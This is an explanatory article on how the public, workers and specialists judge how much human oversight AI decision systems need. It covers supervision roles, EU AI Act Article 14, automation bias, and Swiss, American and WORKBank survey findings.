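# How people judge how much human oversight AI systems need

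## What "how much oversight" can mean

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by people who can check, correct or stop it. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and employers use them to sort job applications. In each case, somebody has to decide how closely people should supervise the system. Lawmakers decide part of this, and the organisations that build and use the systems decide much of the rest. Researchers have also asked ordinary citizens, workers and specialists for their views. An oversight judgement is a person's view of how much human oversight a given AI system needs or should have.

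"How much oversight" may refer to who makes the decision, how much help the machine needs to work properly, or whether a public authority inspects the company that built it. Two surveys can therefore use nearly the same words but measure different things, which makes their results hard to compare.

### What a supervisor does

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe supervision as a loop. The supervisor monitors the system, assesses whether its behaviour poses a risk, decides whether to act, and then intervenes or leaves things alone. Their example is a hospital tool that searches head CT scans for bleeding. A radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed, judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, changes its report, and then resumes monitoring.

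The radiologist oversees the tool in real time, case by case. Other supervisors work further from the individual patient. A developer may track the tool's errors over many scans and retrain it, and a compliance officer may check that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties. Most people who hear "human supervisor" probably picture the radiologist, although the developer may prevent more harm.

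A person assigned to oversee an AI system may not be able to do it effectively. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor is effective only if they meet four conditions. The first is causal power, which a supervisor with a broken stop button lacks. The second is epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. The third is self-control, which a supervisor lacks if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, because someone who doesn't care about the risk, or who wants the harm, will not prevent it. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

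### From human-only decisions to full automation

Human involvement in decisions falls along a range. At one end, a person decides without any AI. With a human in the loop, a person makes or approves each decision and the AI system assists. With a human on the loop, the AI system decides while a person watches and can intervene. At the other end, under full automation, the system decides and nobody is ready to correct the individual case.

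*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. This role complicates the far end of the range, because people can supervise a system without taking part in individual decisions. For example, a bank could let software decide every loan application automatically and still employ people to study each month's refusals for signs of discrimination.

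Partial oversight also varies. In a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that reviewers may look at every output or only a sample, and that the law may require a review always or only when an affected person requests one. One bank's staff might reread one refusal in fifty, while another's reopen a case only after a complaint. Both banks could advertise that a human is involved, but an applicant might see a large difference between them.

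### Two scales

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed Swiss residents about seven decisions, including lending, hiring and medical diagnosis. They asked for the optimal way to make each decision and offered four arrangements plus "I don't know" as answers.

| Answer option | What the respondent endorses | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|
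| AI only | The system decides "independently and automatically" | Full automation |
| AI decision with human oversight | The system decides, but a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | Human on the loop |
| AI-assisted human decision | A human decides, with advice from the system | Human in the loop |
| Human only | A human decides "without the involvement of AI" | No AI |

The second option's label contains the words "human oversight", but respondents who pick the third option want at least as much human control, so the share choosing the second leaves out people who want oversight. In the second option's description, the human also *always* checks. If that check comes before the bank sends its letter, the second option is close to having a human in the loop, who approves each decision. Baumann and colleagues merge the two middle options in part of their analysis, under the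 name human-AI collaboration.

The other main scale comes from research on work. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, studied AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps on a user's behalf, using software tools. Their Human Agency Scale describes how much human involvement a task calls for:

- **H1:** the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
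- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** agent and human work as equal partners and outperform either alone.
- **H4:** the agent requires human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The Human Agency Scale starts from the human, unlike the levels of driving automation, L0 to L5, which start from the machine. A higher level on the scale does not mean a better one. Shao and colleagues regard H1 and H2 as suited to automation and H3 to H5 as suited to augmentation, in which technology adds to what a worker can do.

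The scale's meaning depends on the wording of the question. Workers rated "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete a task effectively, on a scale from none to essential. The survey first prompted them to think about features of the task, such as uncertainty or the need for expertise. Shao and colleagues call the result the worker's *desired* level, though the question is about need. A separate question covered desire more directly: how much would the worker want an AI system to do the whole task if it could? AI specialists rated the same tasks with the same rubrics, drawing on what existing systems can do.

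The Swiss options concern who has authority over the decision, while the Human Agency Scale concerns how much the AI system depends on a person, so one scale should not be converted into the other. A clerk who spends all day supplying missing figures to an AI agent is deeply involved but may have no authority to overrule it, and a judge may have full authority over a system that needs no help. The Human Agency Scale also has no step for keeping AI out altogether, because AI assistance is a premise of the question.

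### Five questions about one loan

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide whether a person should get a loan, based on their credit history. A researcher could ask at least five things about it.

1. Is it acceptable to use AI for this decision? Baumann and colleagues asked this separately from their question about arrangements, on a five-point scale from "not acceptable at all" to "definitely acceptable".
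2. Which arrangement does the person prefer? The four Swiss options are one way to ask.
3. How much human input does the task technically require? This is what the definitions of H1 to H5 describe.
4. Will the system keep needing supervision? The answer is a forecast, and neither study asked for one. The specialists who worked with Shao and colleagues rated current capability, and the Swiss respondents were to think of AI systems in use today and their obvious further developments.
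5. Should government oversee AI? Here the object of supervision is usually a company. The AI Office, a European Union body, can order companies within its remit to give it access to their AI systems, and can fine them. None of that puts a person beside the loan decision.

Two imaginary people show how far the answers can diverge.

| Question | A credit analyst | A loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI use acceptable here? | Yes | No |
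| Which arrangement is best? | AI-assisted human decision | Human only |
| How much human input does the task require? | Little (H2) | None (H1) |
| Will the system keep needing supervision? | Yes | No |
| Should government oversee such systems? | No | Yes |

The analyst's views on oversight are compatible with one another. She thinks software predicts repayment well, so its use seems acceptable to her and the need for human input small. She still wants a colleague to make the final decision, because a refused applicant deserves an explanation from someone who can answer for it. She expects supervision to remain necessary because a model's accuracy can decline as conditions change (model drift). She trusts the bank's own auditors more than she trusts a ministry.

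The applicant is just as consistent. He grants that the machine is accurate and expects it to stay accurate without anyone's help. But he objects to being judged by a machine at all, and he would like the state to keep banks from judging applicants this way.

The five questions are partly related. Someone who finds any use of AI in lending unacceptable but picks "AI only" as the best arrangement would seem to contradict themselves. But the questions call for different kinds of evidence. The third has a factual answer that a test can check, and the fourth will eventually have one. The other three depend largely on values, on which machine learning specialists have no special authority. Whether the analyst counts as a supporter of oversight depends on which question a researcher asks her.

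### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including the system in the loan example. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, a system that scores a person's creditworthiness is high-risk even if it only supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, but a chatbot that only helps applicants fill in the form is not.

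The article obliges the provider (the company that develops the system) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Lauber-Rönsberg explained in her talk that the organisation using the system (the "deployer" in the Act) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

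Article 14 does not prescribe a particular oversight arrangement. A bank could comply with a human on the loop, without having an employee approve each loan, though a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automation. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance by features such as the face. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

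As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A credit-scoring system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

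### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to act on wrong advice from the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring tasks with older automation, and of over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and the supervisor's accountability.

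This matters for anyone who wants a human supervisor to catch mistakes. Suppose a loan officer signs every decision after reading the system's score, as the credit analyst wants. If the officer signs whatever the score suggests, the only difference from full automation is the signature. Gaube and colleagues warn of this illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Applicants still gain a named person to complain to, but they don't get a second opinion.

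Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions for doctors, cites a vignette experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which people judge short case descriptions that the researchers vary at random. Clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate when they saw AI recommendations with a systematic bias, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Even when the advice is good, doctors may not improve on it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who worked with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI on its own.

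Deference can fade over time, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits. People can also defer too little, overriding correct outputs because they distrust the system or are too confident in themselves.

Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right, so laziness is a poor explanation for automation bias. If nothing bad follows for some time, this inattention becomes a habit that psychologists have called "learned carelessness". A very reliable system may thus be especially hard to supervise, because the person watching it has stopped expecting its rare errors.

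Remedies for automation bias have had inconsistent benefits. Supervisors can train on cases in which the system fails. They can also form their own view of a case before seeing the system's score, so that the score doesn't influence how they read the file. Article 14 requires only that supervisors be enabled to stay aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. Workplace rules are part of that context, and well-meant ones can backfire. For example, a loan officer who must justify overrides in writing, but not agreements, may let a doubtful refusal stand.

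## Opinion surveys of the general public

Surveys are the most common way to study what the public thinks of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. Many surveys ask whether people like, trust or fear AI, but fewer let people choose between a supervised system and an unsupervised one. In each of two surveys that do, one Swiss and one American, fewer than one answer in ten favoured leaving the decision to AI alone. It is harder to establish how many people would accept a supervised system and how many want no AI at all.

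### Seven decisions in Switzerland

Baumann and colleagues asked two samples of Swiss adults about their four arrangements, from "AI only" to "human only". The polling firm gfs Bern surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, in November 2022. The firm set quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers so that each sample also matched the population in education and political orientation. To catch careless respondents, the survey included a question about favourite colours with an instruction to tick "Red" and "Green" regardless of preference. The researchers dropped anyone who didn't follow it.

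Respondents first read a short explanation of AI as software that learns from data and can make decisions or predictions. The examples included Alexa, self-driving cars, Amazon's recommendations and facial recognition. Respondents were asked to set aside "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the Terminator films. This makes their answers about loans, for example, less likely to reflect a fear of such systems. But Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may also have implied that worries about advanced AI are foolish. Another example, content moderation, is close to one of the seven decisions, but none of the examples resembled a system that advises on parole.

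The seven decisions were:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium from a person's claims history
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient from medical data
- choosing an applicant for a job interview from a CV
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Answers depended heavily on the type of decision. Only about 3% of respondents would accept AI without human oversight for ending a therapy. About 40% found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news, though this figure appears to come from the separate question on acceptability. Prisoner release, ending therapy and hiring had the lowest acceptance in both waves.

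Baumann and colleagues put the share of people who wanted a human-only decision in 2023 at about 40% for these three decisions and medical diagnosis. That figure must be too high for diagnosis, because the least educated of their three education groups wanted the most human control over diagnosis, and only 30.9% of that group chose "human only".

### How the answers changed between 2022 and 2023

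Averaged over all seven decisions, the answers were as follows.

| Answer (code) | 2022 | 2023 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only (1) | 7.90% | 6.67% | −1.23 |
| AI decision with human oversight (2) | 29.98% | 26.07% | −3.91 |
| AI-assisted human decision (3) | 42.08% | 40.61% | −1.47 |
| Human only (4) | 18.04% | 25.52% | +7.48 |
| I don't know (left out) | 2.00% | 1.14% | −0.86 |

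The codes turn each answer into a number, so that a higher average means more human control. To get the average, multiply each share by its code, add the results, and divide by the total share of people who gave one of the four answers:

- 2022: (1 × 7.90 + 2 × 29.98 + 3 × 42.08 + 4 × 18.04) ÷ 98.00 ≈ 2.72
- 2023: (1 × 6.67 + 2 × 26.07 + 3 × 40.61 + 4 × 25.52) ÷ 98.87 ≈ 2.86

A note under one of the paper's tables lists the codes in reverse, but the published averages only make sense in this order. For individual decisions, the average rose from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans and from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums. The increase was statistically significant in five of the seven decisions. Acceptance of AI fell significantly in four or five (the paper gives both numbers).

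The increase of 0.14 among Swiss respondents came from "human only", the only answer that gained support. The combined share of the two middle answers, which pair a human with an AI system, fell from 72.1% to 66.7%. Baumann and colleagues describe the result as an increased demand for human oversight. If oversight means supervising an AI system, however, demand for it fell, while more people wanted no AI system at all. A hospital that responded to public opinion by having a doctor check the software would still face objections from the people who moved to "human only".

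The average also treats each step between answers as equally large. Going from AI advice to no AI may be a much bigger step for a respondent than going from a human who checks to a human who decides.

### Why the survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change

Baumann and colleagues frame their study around the boom in generative AI and call the boom "associated" with the shift. They say that their data do not reveal what caused the shift, so the study does not establish whether ChatGPT was responsible.

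Different people answered the two waves, so the results cannot show whether a particular person moved from "AI-assisted human decision" to "human only", or whether many people each moved by one step. Some of the difference between the waves could also come from who agreed to take part. Weighting corrects for known differences in age or education, but not for unmeasured ones such as how closely each group follows technology news.

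Following the same people through both waves would have solved that problem but not a larger one, which is that other events in Switzerland during that year and a half could also have changed people's views. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI rose steeply, and parliament took up the subject more often. Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks, collapsed in March 2023, which might have affected how people felt about loan decisions. With only two waves, it is also impossible to know whether acceptance was already falling before ChatGPT.

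Researchers would ideally measure ChatGPT's effect by comparing people who had encountered it with similar people who had not. But by the summer of 2023, only 54 respondents (3.6%) had never heard of it, and they probably differed from everyone else in other ways too. Nearly half had tried it, but they had chosen to, so comparing them with non-users would not isolate its effect either.

Respondents may also have understood the question differently in 2023 than in 2022. When they read "artificial intelligence", they may have pictured a recommendation system in 2022 and a chatbot that invents facts in 2023. The survey began with an explanation meant to prevent this, but Baumann and colleagues cannot be sure it worked.

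### Education, language, gender and age

The largest shift was among French speakers. The share who wanted only humans to decide on ending a therapy rose from 30.2% to 56.5%, compared with a rise from 28.4% to 31.6% among German speakers. ChatGPT reached both groups at about the same time, so its release alone does not explain the difference well. Baumann and colleagues suggest that French-language and German-language media may have presented AI differently, though they did not test this.

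People with less education also became more sceptical. In the group with only general education, the share choosing "human only" for medical diagnosis rose from 17.6% to 30.9%. Women's acceptance of AI fell significantly in five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. Women were more doubtful than men about AI in medical diagnosis, but the study found no significant gender difference in the average across all seven decisions.

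Baumann and colleagues conclude that the boom widened gaps between groups. Their figures support this much better for language than for gender or education. Each estimated gap has a standard error, which indicates how much the estimate would typically vary between samples. Because the samples are separate, the standard error for a change in a gap is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the earlier and later gaps.

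| Gap | 2022 (standard error) | 2023 (standard error) | Growth (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French vs German speakers: human control over ending therapy | −0.01 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.06) | 0.34 (0.10) |
| General education vs university: human control over diagnosis | 0.11 (0.05) | 0.23 (0.06) | 0.12 (0.08) |
| Men vs women: acceptance of AI in diagnosis | 0.37 (0.12) | 0.51 (0.09) | 0.14 (0.15) |

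The language gap grew by more than three times its standard error, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The gender gap grew by less than its standard error, so it may not have grown at all. The education gap shrank on human control over fake news and hiring.

People aged 40 to 64 wanted somewhat more human control than people under 40, but those over 65 did not clearly differ from the youngest group. Neither political orientation nor digital skills made a clear difference.

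Biały and colleagues report that across many countries, younger people, men and the more educated tend to view AI more favourably. But in a study of schoolteachers in six countries, age, gender and education had no significant effect on trust in educational AI. And in an American study of AI judges, members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did.

Recent American polls suggest that the age pattern may no longer hold. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The 2026 figure for all adults was 39%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar reversal on military uses. Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) opposed letting the military use AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the oldest respondents (born before 1946) supported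 it by 47% to 32%. These questions were about attitudes to AI rather than supervision, so they do not show that young Americans want more human oversight, but they make it risky to assume that a younger public will ask for less.

### Five decisions in the United States

The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University, surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. This survey, its latest, asked about AI's role in five kinds of decision: hiring, lending, college admission, parole and who gets priority for a medical procedure. The university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would leave the final decision to unsupervised AI. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved at all.

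Support for a limited role also varied. In the survey, 34% would let AI assist in hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would in parole decisions. Even if 54% rejected any AI in parole decisions and a full 10% would let it decide alone, another 10% must have given some other answer. They may have wanted AI to make the final decision under supervision or had no opinion, so the 26% may not include everyone who would accept supervised AI in parole.

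Using AI is clearly different from being willing to let it decide. In the same survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, and 27% used AI every day. Many respondents also knew little about how AI works. When asked whether twelve statements about it were accurate, they got 48% right on average, about as many as they would by guessing. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. These scores are a reason not to rely on the public to judge how much supervision a system technically needs. They are a weaker reason to discount the public's view on who should have the final say over parole, which is largely a question of values.

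The project's earlier waves offer limited evidence on whether these results are stable. Rutgers University's *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* covers a summer 2025 survey of 1,728 New Jersey residents, of whom 7% to 9% said that AI should make the final decision on the same five matters. Support for AI as the final decision-maker was therefore below 10% in two successive summers, though one survey covered a single state and the other the whole country.

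The first wave, in late 2024, covered other tasks. Rutgers University's *Survey Reveals Concerns and Adoption Trends Around AI’s Rising Influence* reports that 48% supported AI for household chores, while 57% disapproved of AI performing surgery and 53% disapproved of AI driving vehicles. Those questions measured approval of AI performing a task, so they cannot be used to extend the 2026 results back to 2024.

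All of these results come from people who answer surveys online. The market research company PureSpectrum recruited respondents to fill quotas instead of drawing names at random from the population. The researchers then weighted the answers by characteristics including education, internet use and whether people live in a city. Even after this weighting, people who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than the general public, so the survey would understate opposition to AI if they are.

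A vaguer question can produce a much larger majority. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 8 in 10 Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Someone who wants no AI involved in parole decisions could agree with that, and so could someone who would let software decide every case as long as an official could switch it off.

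### Comparing the Swiss and American figures

About a quarter of the Swiss answers in 2023 were "human only", while roughly half of Americans in 2026 wanted no AI in the decisions they were asked about. These surveys don't show that Americans are twice as hostile to AI as the Swiss.

The Swiss average includes fake news and insurance premiums, which worry people less. For the most consequential decisions, the Swiss figure was about 40%, which removes much of the apparent gap between the two surveys. The surveys also asked about slightly different decisions under the same names. Swiss respondents judged selecting a person for an interview, while Americans judged hiring. In medicine, the Swiss survey asked about diagnosing a patient and ending a therapy, while the American one asked who should get priority for a procedure.

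The answer options also differed. The Swiss survey fully described two ways of combining human and machine, including one in which a human would always check. This gave people who dislike AI but would accept it under supervision an obvious option to choose. If the compromise is less attractive or harder to find, more people may choose one of the extremes. The explanation of AI at the start of the Swiss survey may also have affected the answers.

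Both surveys used quotas, but different firms recruited the respondents, and each may have missed different kinds of people. The surveys were also three years apart. The Swiss share for "human only" rose by more than seven points in half that time, so a Swiss survey in 2026 might have had quite different results. There may still be a real difference between the countries, but these percentages are not enough to estimate its size.

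Comparisons within each survey are safer than comparisons between surveys, because the same people answered similar questions about different decisions. An American who accepted AI assistance in hiring but not in parole chose from the same options both times.

### How the task changes the answer

Biały and colleagues found that the task or purpose often matters more than the technology. In a 2024 American study, more than 80% of people supported using risk-assessment software in emergencies such as hurricanes. Fewer than 45% supported using it to judge whether someone might commit a violent crime, and 36% to judge whether someone might break immigration law.

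Other studies in the review suggest that attitudes depend on the kind of judgement a task requires. In an American experiment from 2018, people rated algorithms and human managers about equally fair at scheduling or assigning work. They rated algorithms less fair than managers at hiring and evaluating staff, because they thought a machine lacked intuition and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by one. In Japan, people trusted a government chatbot more with questions about sorting waste than with questions about parenting. Biały and colleagues conclude that human control is consistently among the most important influences on attitudes to AI, but matters less in routine or mechanical tasks.

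A YouGov poll of American workers fits this pattern. It found that 61% would definitely not be willing to let AI decide whether they or a colleague is laid off. The share was 49% for raises and promotions, 42% for performance evaluations, and 31% for assigning daily tasks and setting schedules. Resistance was greater for decisions with higher stakes, so the poll can't show how much of it comes from the importance of the decision and how much from the kind of judgement involved.

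The 31% also understates the opposition, since it leaves out people who were only probably unwilling. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job where their direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned tasks and schedules.

Generalizing about a whole sector can mislead, as healthcare shows. Biały and colleagues found that people across several studies expected AI to bring the greatest benefits in healthcare, but Baumann and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which medicine was among the fields with the lowest acceptance of AI. These findings can both be right, because a patient may expect AI to catch more tumours and still want a doctor to decide what happens next. Respondents to the Swiss survey found AI more acceptable for diagnosis than for choosing job applicants, but they rated ending a therapy among the least acceptable uses.

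Some polls do not separate objections to AI from objections to unsupervised AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked whether Americans would be comfortable with an AI tool screening applications. Only 23% were comfortable with it for health insurance claims, 27% for bank loans and 30% for jobs. "Screening" might mean that the software rejects applications by itself or that it sorts them for a person to decide on. Respondents had to guess which was meant, so they may have been answering different questions.

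### Mixed findings on weapons

Much of the evidence in the review suggests that people want human control most of all over weapons. In a global online survey from 2015, 67% of respondents wanted an international ban on all lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, and 71% would rather their own country used remotely operated weapons if it went to war. Participants in British focus groups in 2022 could accept AI in military logistics but not in decisions to kill.

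Opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances, however. An American experiment from 2015 described them differently to different people. Support was 41% when the weapons were for attack and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they protected American soldiers and worked better. A 2024 study in Japan found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. Participants cared more about sparing civilians. Biały and colleagues take this as a sign that human oversight may matter less to public acceptance of military AI than researchers had thought.

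The Japanese result is a serious counterexample to the idea that people always want a human in charge when lives are at stake. But it doesn't show that opinion has changed since 2015, because the studies asked different questions of different populations. Japanese respondents were more favourable to such weapons when they were used to defend their own country, and people who picture an incoming missile may care more about a fast reaction than about having a human operator.

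In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans opposed military use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it. The question did not specify whether an officer would have to approve each target. Some opponents might accept this use if approval were required, and some supporters may have assumed it was.

### Would people relax their demands if AI performed better?

If people want supervision only because they expect AI to make mistakes, better performance should reduce their demand for it. Gallup has measured part of this, namely how well Americans think AI performs compared with people. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI performs worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of this shift was toward the view that AI does about as well as people. The share who thought AI was better hardly changed,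 except for helping students with homework or studying, where it rose from 26% to 29%. Views on hiring recommendations stayed the same.

Americans' overall opinion of AI has worsened over the past year. The share who believe that it does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and the share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. People may be growing more wary of AI even as they come to think better of its abilities.

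Gallup's comparison of AI with people covers a longer period, though, from 2023 to 2026. Over those years the "more harm than good" figure barely moved, from 40% to 39%, and trust in businesses was somewhat higher at the end than at the start. Gallup found that more Americans think AI is catching up with people, but it did not ask who should supervise AI, so its results do not show whether those Americans would be content with less human oversight.

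The March 2026 Quinnipiac poll tested the idea more directly. Interviewers called 1,397 adults at randomly generated phone numbers and asked whose information they would prefer to rely on if it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Of those surveyed, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% only the human, and 3% only the AI.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thinks the result reflects the low trust in AI throughout the poll. A simpler possibility is that respondents assumed two readers catch more than one. The question specified that the AI beats a human working alone, but not that it beats a human and an AI working together. The assumption is reasonable but may be wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The pollsters could have tested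 whether accuracy was the issue by asking another group to suppose that the combination was less accurate than the AI.

The poll also had no comparison group that answered without being told about the AI's accuracy, so there is no way to tell whether this made people more willing to do without the human. The information may have persuaded some people while leaving a large majority in favour of both.

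The 14% who wanted only the human chose the less accurate source even though they could have had both, so fewer errors would probably not be enough to make them accept AI. Similarly, in a 2020 American study included in the review by Biały and colleagues, telling people that AI was better at diagnosis did not increase their trust in it. Their trust rose sharply when they could choose between an AI and a human doctor and the researchers nudged them strongly towards the AI. The study suggests that having a choice made people feel more in control.

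Performance still matters to people. In another American experiment in the review, participants thought accuracy was more important than equality for high-stakes predictions. Overall, the evidence suggests that a better system would satisfy some people, but that others want a human present for reasons that have little to do with error rates.

### Evidence from outside Europe and the United States

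Much less is known about oversight judgements elsewhere. Of the publications that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% dealt with the United States, 8.4% with China, 6.0% with Japan and 5.6% with India. They also cite an earlier review of research on whether people consider algorithms fair, which found that almost all the data came from Western democracies.

Attitudes to AI differ greatly between regions. In a 2020 survey of 142 countries, 47% of people in North America and 49% in Latin America were concerned that AI would be harmful. The figure was 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. In a 2019 survey, 67% of people in China accepted facial recognition, compared with 50% in the United States, 48% in Britain and 38% in Germany.

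These regional differences have persisted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, while North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous. Attitudes within a country can still change quickly, as in India, where nervousness rose by 14 percentage points in a single year.

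In its survey, Ipsos asked people whether AI products make them excited or nervous and whether the products' benefits outweigh their drawbacks, but not whether a person should check a system's decisions. The results therefore don't show that people in Asia want less human oversight. Someone may be excited about AI because they expect a competent person to be in charge of it.

Studies from Japan show that people can welcome AI in one area and reject it in another. In a survey from 2015 and 2016, respondents generally supported using machines in disaster prevention and military operations but rejected them for raising children. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 citizens, many recognised the potential benefits of AI in healthcare but preferred a human caregiver. Japan has an ageing population and too few healthcare workers, so these respondents had more reason than most to accept a machine.

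## Surveys that compare workers, developers and specialists

People who answer opinion polls mostly judge AI as people it might be used on, for example by a bank or a court. Workers know the tasks an AI system would take over, and AI specialists know what the software can do. Shao and colleagues asked both groups to rate the same tasks on the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1 (the AI agent works alone) to H5 (continuous human involvement is essential). Their database, WORKBank, contains ratings of 844 tasks in 104 occupations by 1,500 American workers and 52 AI experts.

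The workers chose more human involvement than the experts did on nearly half of the tasks. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that workers prefer more involvement than the technology requires. But the workers were asked what the task needs, so many of them may simply have had less confidence in the software.

### How WORKBank collected its ratings

The tasks come from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists what people do in each occupation. Shao and colleagues kept tasks that people do regularly and can do on a computer, such as a credit analyst's task of studying financial statements to judge the risk of a loan. This leaves out most physical work. They recruited workers between January and May 2025 through LinkedIn, flyers and two online platforms, Prolific and Upwork, and kept only occupations with at least ten participants. The sample resembled the American workforce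 by sector but was somewhat younger.

Each worker began with a short spoken interview and could correct the transcript along the way. Its five open questions covered what they do for a living, which tasks fill their time, which tools they use, how they carry out their three most time-consuming tasks, and how they imagine using AI. Shao and colleagues wanted people to have their actual work in mind when they gave their ratings, and chose speech because it is quicker than typing. Because everyone took the interview, there is no way to tell whether it changed the ratings. The final question, about AI, may also have raised hopes or worries just before the ratings began.

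Workers then rated tasks they had done themselves. For each one, they reported how much they enjoyed it, how much they would worry about losing their job if AI could do it, and how much they would want AI to do all of it. They then answered some further questions about the task before saying how much collaboration it would need.

The 52 experts who rated the same tasks were specialists in AI, not in lending or law. Twenty-five were PhD students, 15 worked in industry, and 12 were professors or postdoctoral researchers. Shao and colleagues found them by word of mouth, and 14 were at Stanford, the team's university. At least two experts rated each task, with further reviews to keep their ratings close.

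A majority vote then gave each task one level from the workers and one from the experts. Workers supplied an average of at most about eight ratings per task, so with five levels to choose from, three votes could be enough to win. If two experts rated a task and disagreed, its level depended on how the tie was broken.

### Where workers and experts differed

| Result of the two votes | Share of tasks | Approximate number |
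|---|---|---|
| Same level | 26.9% | 227 |
| Workers chose more human involvement | 47.5% | 401 |
| Experts chose more human involvement | 25.6% | 216 |

The two groups' match rate of 26.9% is not much better than chance. If both had picked from the five levels at random, they would have matched on 20% of tasks, and on more if both favoured the middle of the scale, as they often did. But the match rate doesn't distinguish small disagreements, such as H2 against H3, from large ones, such as H1 against H5.

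Where the groups differed, workers chose the higher level about 65% of the time. That is a clear tendency with many exceptions, and the exceptions are easy to lose in a summary that says workers want more human involvement than experts think necessary. Among the ten occupations with the largest differences, the workers' most common level was higher in seven and the experts' in three. Some examples from both groups are:

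| Occupation | Most common level among workers | Most common level among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial examiners | H4 | H1 |
| Lawyers | H3 | H2 |
| Medical transcriptionists | H2 | H1 |
| Public relations specialists | H3 | H4 |
| Transportation planners | H3 | H4 |
| Aerospace engineers | H3 | H5 |

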